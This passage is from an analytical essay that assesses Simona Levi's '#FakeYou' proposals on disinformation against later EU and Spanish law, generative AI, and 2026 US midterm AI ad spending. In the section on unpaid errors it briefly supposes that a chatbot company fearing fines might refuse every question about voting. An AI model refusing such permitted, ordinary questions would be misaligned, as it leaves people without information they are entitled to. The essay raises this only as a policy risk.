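| Sum spent | €12,000 |
| Audience chosen | Residents over 60 in three districts |
| Advertiser's location | The same city |

The label on the news item about a 40% rise shows readers that the mayor's opponents bought the article, that they aimed it at older people, and that burglaries fell by about 4% over the full year. If the label left out the payment, the party and the site would both be liable.

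### Who would judge the label

Most lines in the example are easy to audit because an inspector can compare the sum with the invoice and ask the police for their totals. The reason for leaving out the annual figures is harder to audit. If inspectors accepted any reason, that line would be worthless, but if they rejected "the latest quarter" as a reason, they would be deciding how a party may argue about crime.

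Levi argues that the law would judge procedure, not opinion, by applying objective tests of care, and so would not create a "Ministry of Truth". The test is workable because Spanish courts already ask whether a journalist took reasonable care, but they usually do so after a particular person claims harm. Under the new law, a regulator could act without any victim, and "#FakeYou" does not say who would appoint it. The book also warns that handing the fight against false news to a government body or a company puts fundamental rights at risk. Its scheme cannot work without a regulator, yet when it discusses four measures on political advertising proposed by a British parliamentary committee, it endorses three and leaves out the one that called for a regulator.

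Levi and Carles also claim that information is no longer a form of free expression when it comes from an institution or somebody pays for it. This is too strong, since a charity that buys a newspaper page to denounce a minister is paying and speaking at the same time. The 2019 draft cites a Council of Europe recommendation that applies freedom of expression to commercial and political advertising, with limits for reasons such as public health and the democratic process. The label can be justified without that claim, because a state may require disclosure from paid speakers, as it already does with many advertisements.

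Readers might also ignore the label. In a 2021 Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung article, Levi cites a Spanish study of 2,000 people in which six in ten said they could tell true news from false, but 86% failed to when tested. Only 5.8% said they compared or verified information. She treats this as evidence of the problem, but it also suggests that few people would study a table of sources. The label could still be useful if journalists and rival parties read it, since a false entry would give them a specific statement to disprove. But a publisher willing to hide a payment could also leave it off the label, and detecting the omission would require access to the accounts.

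### Reviews and political reception

Albizu Rivas (2021) reviewed the book favourably in a Spanish sociology journal, under the title *Levi, Simona*. He praises the book's clear language and specific examples and counts it among the essential works on the subject. Most of the review is summary, and he raises none of the objections above.

The Böll Foundation, which is close to Germany's Green party, published the proposal in a dossier on disinformation that European governments sponsor in their own countries. This article and one in openDemocracy brought the proposal to readers outside Spain, but in both Xnet was presenting its own proposal, so neither was an independent assessment.

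Two Spanish writers share parts of the diagnosis, though neither discusses the book. The constitutional lawyer Cotino Hueso (2022), in *Quién, cómo y qué regular (o no regular) frente a la desinformación*, argues that legal definitions and regulation leave many forms of disinformation untouched. Sierra (2025) takes nearly the opposite view to Levi on who is responsible, writing that most, if not all, disinformation arises on social networks and not in the media. He also warns that even democratic governments are tempted to use the fight against disinformation to control critical outlets. His warning applies to Levi's plan, since a government that could fine newspapers for poor verification would have a new way to put pressure on them.

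The Mixed Group's 2024 bill in Congress and Xnet's model law both use the constitution's language about truthful information, but this is not evidence that one influenced the other.

### European and Spanish law since the book

The EU has since adopted part of what #FakeYou proposed. Its regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires a label naming the sponsor and a notice stating the sums paid and explaining any targeting. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover. In the burglary example, readers would now learn that Partido del Valle had bought the article and for how much, but they would not see the annual police figures, because the regulation doesn't require anyone to check the claim.

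Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU instead of complying with the regulation, an effect the book does not discuss. Labels that cost too much to administer can end a form of advertising, and this may hurt a small party with no friendly newspaper more than a large party.

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which began to apply on 8 August 2025, covers two more of the draft's demands. It requires disclosure of who owns the media and how much public authorities spend on advertising in them. Levi (2025), in *The Business of Disinformation and the Law (1)*, welcomes the ownership rules but objects to what she calls the "Media Exemption". Under this exemption, the very largest platforms must normally warn a media outlet and give it 24 hours to reply before they restrict its content for breaking their rules, which they need not do for ordinary users. Levi complains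 that any actor can gain this privilege by declaring itself a media provider, whatever its journalistic standards.

She is right that the process starts with the outlet's own declaration, and #FakeYou objected to the same unequal treatment in 2019. But the outlet must also declare that it is editorially independent and that it answers to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation, and the platform can refuse to accept the declaration. At a hearing in the Congreso de los Diputados in December 2024, a speaker for the Spanish publishers' association CLABE said that its European partner organisation had been very active with the EU institutions during the drafting of the Act, but he did not say that it had asked for the exemption.

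Levi wanted Spain to correct the exemption in its own bill on digital services and the media, although a national law has little room to change an EU regulation that applies directly. According to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley por la que se modifican diversas disposiciones legales* (2025), the governing board of Congress referred the bill for approval in committee on 26 August 2025, and it was still before the chamber in October. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025) presented the bill as a clearer and more effective way to fight illegal content, hate speech and disinformation on digital platforms. In a preliminary text from the ministry, the penalties for breaking the EU's Digital Services Act fall on providers of intermediary services, such as platforms, and not on parties and advertisers that pay for falsehoods.

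The Spanish government has continued to focus on social networks. In a November 2025 speech published by La Moncloa, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called them a "failed state". ZOL FM's *Sánchez anuncia cinco medidas contra redes sociales* reports that he later announced plans to work with prosecutors to investigate possible crimes on the networks, take action against the manipulation of algorithms and hold the networks' owners criminally responsible.

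A preliminary draft law of 2026, the *Anteproyecto de Ley de Publicidad del Sector Público*, comes closer to the book. It covers media companies and online platforms that receive public-sector advertising, and it takes up the Media Freedom Act's requirements for transparency in how authorities allocate the money. Levi and her co-authors worried more about this spending than about party bots. Publishing the sums would let researchers compare an outlet's income with its coverage, but it would not stop a government from rewarding friendly outlets.

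## How the argument fares with generative AI

### AI in the book and in Levi's later statements

Levi and her co-authors finished drafting #FakeYou in March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The book treats artificial intelligence mainly as software that sorts people and information. According to Bernd Fix, whom the book cites in its part on Cambridge Analytica, a machine-learning program applies a model to a huge set of data and predicts how people will behave, often very accurately, although nobody can determine how it reached the result. A campaign can use such predictions to find the few voters most likely to react to a message.

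The chapter on fact-checking is more hopeful. It describes tools such as ClaimBuster, which transcribes political speeches and ranks the sentences by how much they deserve checking. To prepare it, more than 200 people sorted over 20,000 sentences from 30 election debates. #FakeYou recommends using such tools alongside human checkers, and also a legal duty to publish the exact protocols of automated operations. Publishing them would expose a bot that follows fixed instructions, but if Fix is right, it would explain little about a system that learns from data.

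The draft quotes a passage in which the European Commission's expert group expected disinformation to involve chatbots and AI-generated content in the near future. Levi and her co-authors comment only on how leniently the passage treats the media.

The table of contents of the 2024 English update lists no chapter on AI. Levi and her colleagues present the update with the line "The methods and technologies used have differed, but lying is in power's DNA", which gives little reason to treat a new technology as a new problem. In La Marea's September 2024 interview, *Las instituciones han permitido que la tierra libre de Internet sea ocupada*, the interviewer told Levi that AI frightens many people. She replied that when humans invented fire, somebody must have warned that everything would burn. She thought it senseless to demonise a technology and called AI a marvel in fields such as health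 and information. Later, she said that hoaxes on WhatsApp and Telegram can be stopped because all of the hoaxes are financed.

In February 2025 Xnet published an article on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models anyone can download. It argued that open-source communities and civil society can defeat monopolies. A 2026 opinion article for Xnet in Ara again discussed political parties' bots and fake followers, calling them "a means, not the source of the problem", but did not mention generative AI. By the same reasoning, an image generator would also be a means. Levi and Xnet do not draw that conclusion in these texts, so applying the argument to generated content extends her view.

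### The cost of making a falsehood

Making a convincing forgery used to require means that, according to the draft, ordinary people lack. Carlos Merlo said he had writers in Mexico for 4,000 fake blogs, but one person with a chatbot could now fill that many.

AI-generated text would probably be persuasive enough for disinformation. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, a now very old model from 2020, write new ones on the same themes. They asked more than 8,000 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims. About 24% of people who had read nothing agreed, compared with 47% of those who had read the original propaganda and 44% of those who had read GPT-3's version. The experiment measured agreement right after reading, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

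In Spain, Maldita.es investigated TikTok videos in which AI-generated grandparents try to convince viewers that nobody inspects imported food. Such a video once required an elderly actor and a camera. Now a farm lobby, a political party and a teenager could each make one at about the same cost.

However, faking was already fairly cheap. Edited clips and pictures taken out of context circulated around elections long before AI, which is a faster and more accessible tool for the same purpose (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The article in Ara even puts basic online promotion at a twentieth of the cost of a traditional election campaign, whereas Merlo had compared it only with merchandise. That makes it even harder to argue that only a few can afford disinformation.

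Xnet's enthusiasm for open-source AI makes this harder to resolve. Someone who runs a free model on a home computer doesn't pay an agency, so a rule that relies on tracing payments can't work at this stage. Open models may still be worth having, since the alternative is to leave the technology to a few companies. But they let many more people make forgeries, and Levi's account of disinformation has to allow for that.

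Levi can give up the point about production without losing the whole argument, because her rule makes whoever finances the spread of a falsehood responsible for it. Her plan for users to check information is more vulnerable. The draft already described an unfathomable quantity of new material online and a very limited capacity to assess it, and concluded that volunteers had to help the professionals. Generative AI adds to that material but also gives volunteers better tools, so it is hard to say whether it helps the people spreading falsehoods more than the people checking them.

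### Whether cheap content finds an audience

Euronews (2024) made the best case for Levi's position, though it did not discuss her. It argued that an AI-made image or video serves little purpose unless somebody can bring it to a large audience, and that the uproar over AI helps protect big technology companies from being held to account. Its examples included fraudulent cryptocurrency advertisements on Meta's platforms that used celebrities' faces.

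More recently, Spain's Maldita.es found over 26,000 advertisements on Instagram and Facebook, either AI-made or stolen, for fraudulent clothes shops. Swindlers, not governments or large corporations, bought the audience for these advertisements from Meta. The case supports placing a duty on anyone who buys or sells reach, but not the claim that only the powerful can afford it.

A platform's recommendation system can also show users a video from someone they do not follow, even if nobody has paid to promote it. Laboratorio de Periodismo's *Los nuevos contornos de la desinformación 2025* (2025) tracked what eight invented users, some with an ideology and some neutral, saw on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok during the 2024 European election campaign. It found that polarising recommendations were widespread, though eight profiles cannot show how often this happens to real people.

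*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) is the most direct test. It examined 91,452 posts on X that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, the platform's system of user-written corrections. Contrary to what one would predict from Levi's argument, the AI-made posts were significantly more likely than the others to go viral, even though they were more likely to come from small accounts.

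Two features of the study weaken its challenge to Levi's argument. People write notes mostly about posts that have caught their attention, so the sample leaves out the many fakes that nobody saw. The AI-made posts were also more often entertaining, and slightly less believable and less harmful, than other misleading posts. Levi's definition requires massive public harm, and a funny picture with ten million views may do none. But a small account can evidently reach a large audience with a cheaply made post, and future posts of this kind may be more serious.

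Political cases support the same conclusion. EDMO (2026) reported a viral AI-made image that showed Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief and a strong critic of Russia, as a member of the Soviet children's organisation. In California, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, the candidate Spencer Pratt became prominent partly through widely shared AI videos of himself and his opponents, often in comic-book scenes. Fans made many of them without his campaign. Pratt then reposted many of these on his own pages, so a well-known person did help spread them, but supporters had made them unasked.

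These examples make it very hard to defend Levi's statement to La Marea that all messaging-app hoaxes are financed. She supported it with the British riots of 2024, saying that just ten accounts had produced the high-impact messages and had generated €19 million in advertising. As she describes it, that money was earned from attention, not invested by a sponsor to attract it. Banning such earnings would remove one motive, but people who post out of conviction would carry on. The draft states that established media now compete for users with any blog, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that ordinary people cannot reach a mass audience.

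### The 2026 midterm elections in the United States

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements, measured by number rather than spending.

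The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, published running counts during the campaign. The May and September figures are from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures are from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

| Count | Advertisements | Spending | Republican share of spending | Advertisements without AI disclosure |
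|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given | Not given |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 88% | Over 70% |

The group found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for visual signs of AI. It calls its totals an undercount. Advertisements with disclaimers are easier to find, so the true share without them may well be higher.

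By the October count, sponsors had spent an average of more than $600,000 per video. Generating a clip costs a tiny fraction of that, so nearly all the money must have gone on showing the videos to people, which is the part of the business Levi wants to regulate. The sponsors were candidates, parties and the groups around them, which are the kinds of sponsor Levi names. Some of the videos were plainly deceptive. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran an advertisement in which an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender.

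Not all of the $187 million paid for falsehoods, however. The Wesleyan count includes advertisements made only partly with AI, and Rogelberg notes that some campaigns used AI to generate stock footage, such as a handshake. Because the count is based on AI use rather than accuracy, it also leaves out misleading advertisements made without AI.

The figures also cannot settle the argument about reach, because the researchers counted only political advertisements. Videos by Pratt's fans would not appear in such a count, however many people watched them. The midterms show that parties pay for AI-made content on a large scale, but not how much deception spreads without payment.

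It is also unclear whether the spending helped the campaigns. FiftyPlusOne reports growing evidence that AI advertisements can backfire because Americans distrust AI. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, warned in Rogelberg's article that voters may be influenced by a false claim even when they recognise that the advertisement was made with AI, or may stop believing anything.

### Errors and fakes that nobody pays for

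Suppose a chatbot tells voters in Valencia that polling stations close at seven, when they close at eight. Nobody intended the error or paid to spread it. A literal reading of "whoever pays is responsible" would absurdly hold the subscriber who asked the question responsible, because they are the only apparent payer.

Levi could answer that the company behind a popular chatbot is an influential informer, since it would meet the draft's 10% threshold. The company would then have a duty to verify the chatbot's answers, whether or not anyone had paid for them. But the draft is designed for publishing with a writer, an editor and reviewers who look at each item before publication, and no such team can look at millions of answers written on request.

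The duty would have to apply to the system instead. The model law that Levi and Carles published in Revista IDEES gives some basis for this, because it describes dereliction of duty as something that can be measured and punished. An inspector could ask whether the company tested its answers about elections, linked to the electoral authority and corrected the closing time after somebody reported the error. This keeps the book's idea that care matters more than being right. However, it has little to do with following the money, and it carries the risk that Levi sees in heavy fines on platforms, because a company afraid of being punished might refuse to answer any question about voting.

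Publishers that use AI are an easier case for the book's argument. Deck also pointed to a report by Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, on whether AI bots were running several local news sites. One of those sites ran stories under the names of at least three journalists who had not written them. The publisher put those stories out, whatever software produced them, so the book's refusal to accept good faith as an excuse applies well here.

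Levi chooses not to hold individuals responsible for fakes they make without pay, so her proposals would not apply to Pratt's fans. They might apply to Pratt when he reposts a video, since a candidate with a large following has great power to spread information, but only under the version of the duty that applies without payment. If no famous person reposts the fake, nobody has to answer for it under her scheme. She could fairly argue that protecting free expression means accepting this, but the harm is greater now that an amateur's forgery no longer looks amateurish.

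Some AI-made propaganda also makes no factual claim that could be checked. EU DisinfoLab describes videos of Mussolini dancing in a school corridor and Hitler celebrating like Cristiano Ronaldo, and regards them as disinformation tactics that make extremist ideas look like harmless fun. A table of sources beside the Hitler video would be pointless because no viewer believes the scene is real, and a ban would conflict with Levi's objection to treating satire and parody as disinformation.

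### A label for AI and a label for money

European lawmakers have chosen a different label from Xnet's. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make generative systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses such systems professionally to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) must tell the audience. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, though the Commission later proposed more time for marking the output of existing systems. In March 2025, Spain's government approved a preliminary draft law that would make failing to label a deepfake a serious offence.

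The United States has no federal rule on disclosing the use of AI in political advertisements. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that some campaigns disclose it voluntarily and that Democrats want to make disclosure mandatory. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the many advertisements that don't disclose their use of AI.

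An AI label gives the origin of a picture or text, whereas Xnet's label would show who paid for it and list the sources and checks. The table applies both labels to four cases, including the invented burglary article that Partido del Valle bought.

| Case | AI label | Xnet's label |
|---|---|---|
| Paxton's advertisement with the invented monologue | The footage is artificial | The payer, and no source for Talarico's words |
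| An accurate advertisement with a generated handshake | The footage is artificial | The payer, and sources for the claims |
| The burglary article, written by a person | Nothing | The payer, and the annual police figures |
| A fan's unpaid fake of a rival candidate | At most a hidden mark from the generator | Nothing |

The AI label works best on Paxton's advertisement, because viewers learn at once that they are not watching a recording. Naming the payer would add little there, since nobody doubted whose advertisement it was. Naming the payer would help more than an AI label with the burglary article, because its figures are real but selective. Neither label does much about the fan, because the AI Act's duty to tell the audience does not cover personal, non-professional use, and Xnet's label applies only where money or influence is involved.

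Experiments suggest that AI labels have modest effects, and not always useful ones. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested different labels on headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false". Readers assumed that a machine had written the whole headline without supervision. A public health office that used AI to draft an accurate warning would therefore lose some trust if it disclosed this.

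*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some saw it labeled as written by an AI, others saw it labeled as written by a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how much they changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

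Both experiments used text, so a label on a fake video might work better. Neither tested anything like Xnet's label. That label would at least give readers a reason to doubt a particular claim, such as a missing source or a funder with a stake in it, but they would have to read much more than two words.

AI labels could help the powerful people whom Levi wants to expose. In its lessons for policymakers, ISD's *Political Communication and Media Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2024) mentions the practice of discrediting real evidence by claiming that AI made it. A minister caught on tape taking a bribe can now call the recording a deepfake, and an activist who leaked it anonymously may be unable to prove it is real without revealing who recorded it.
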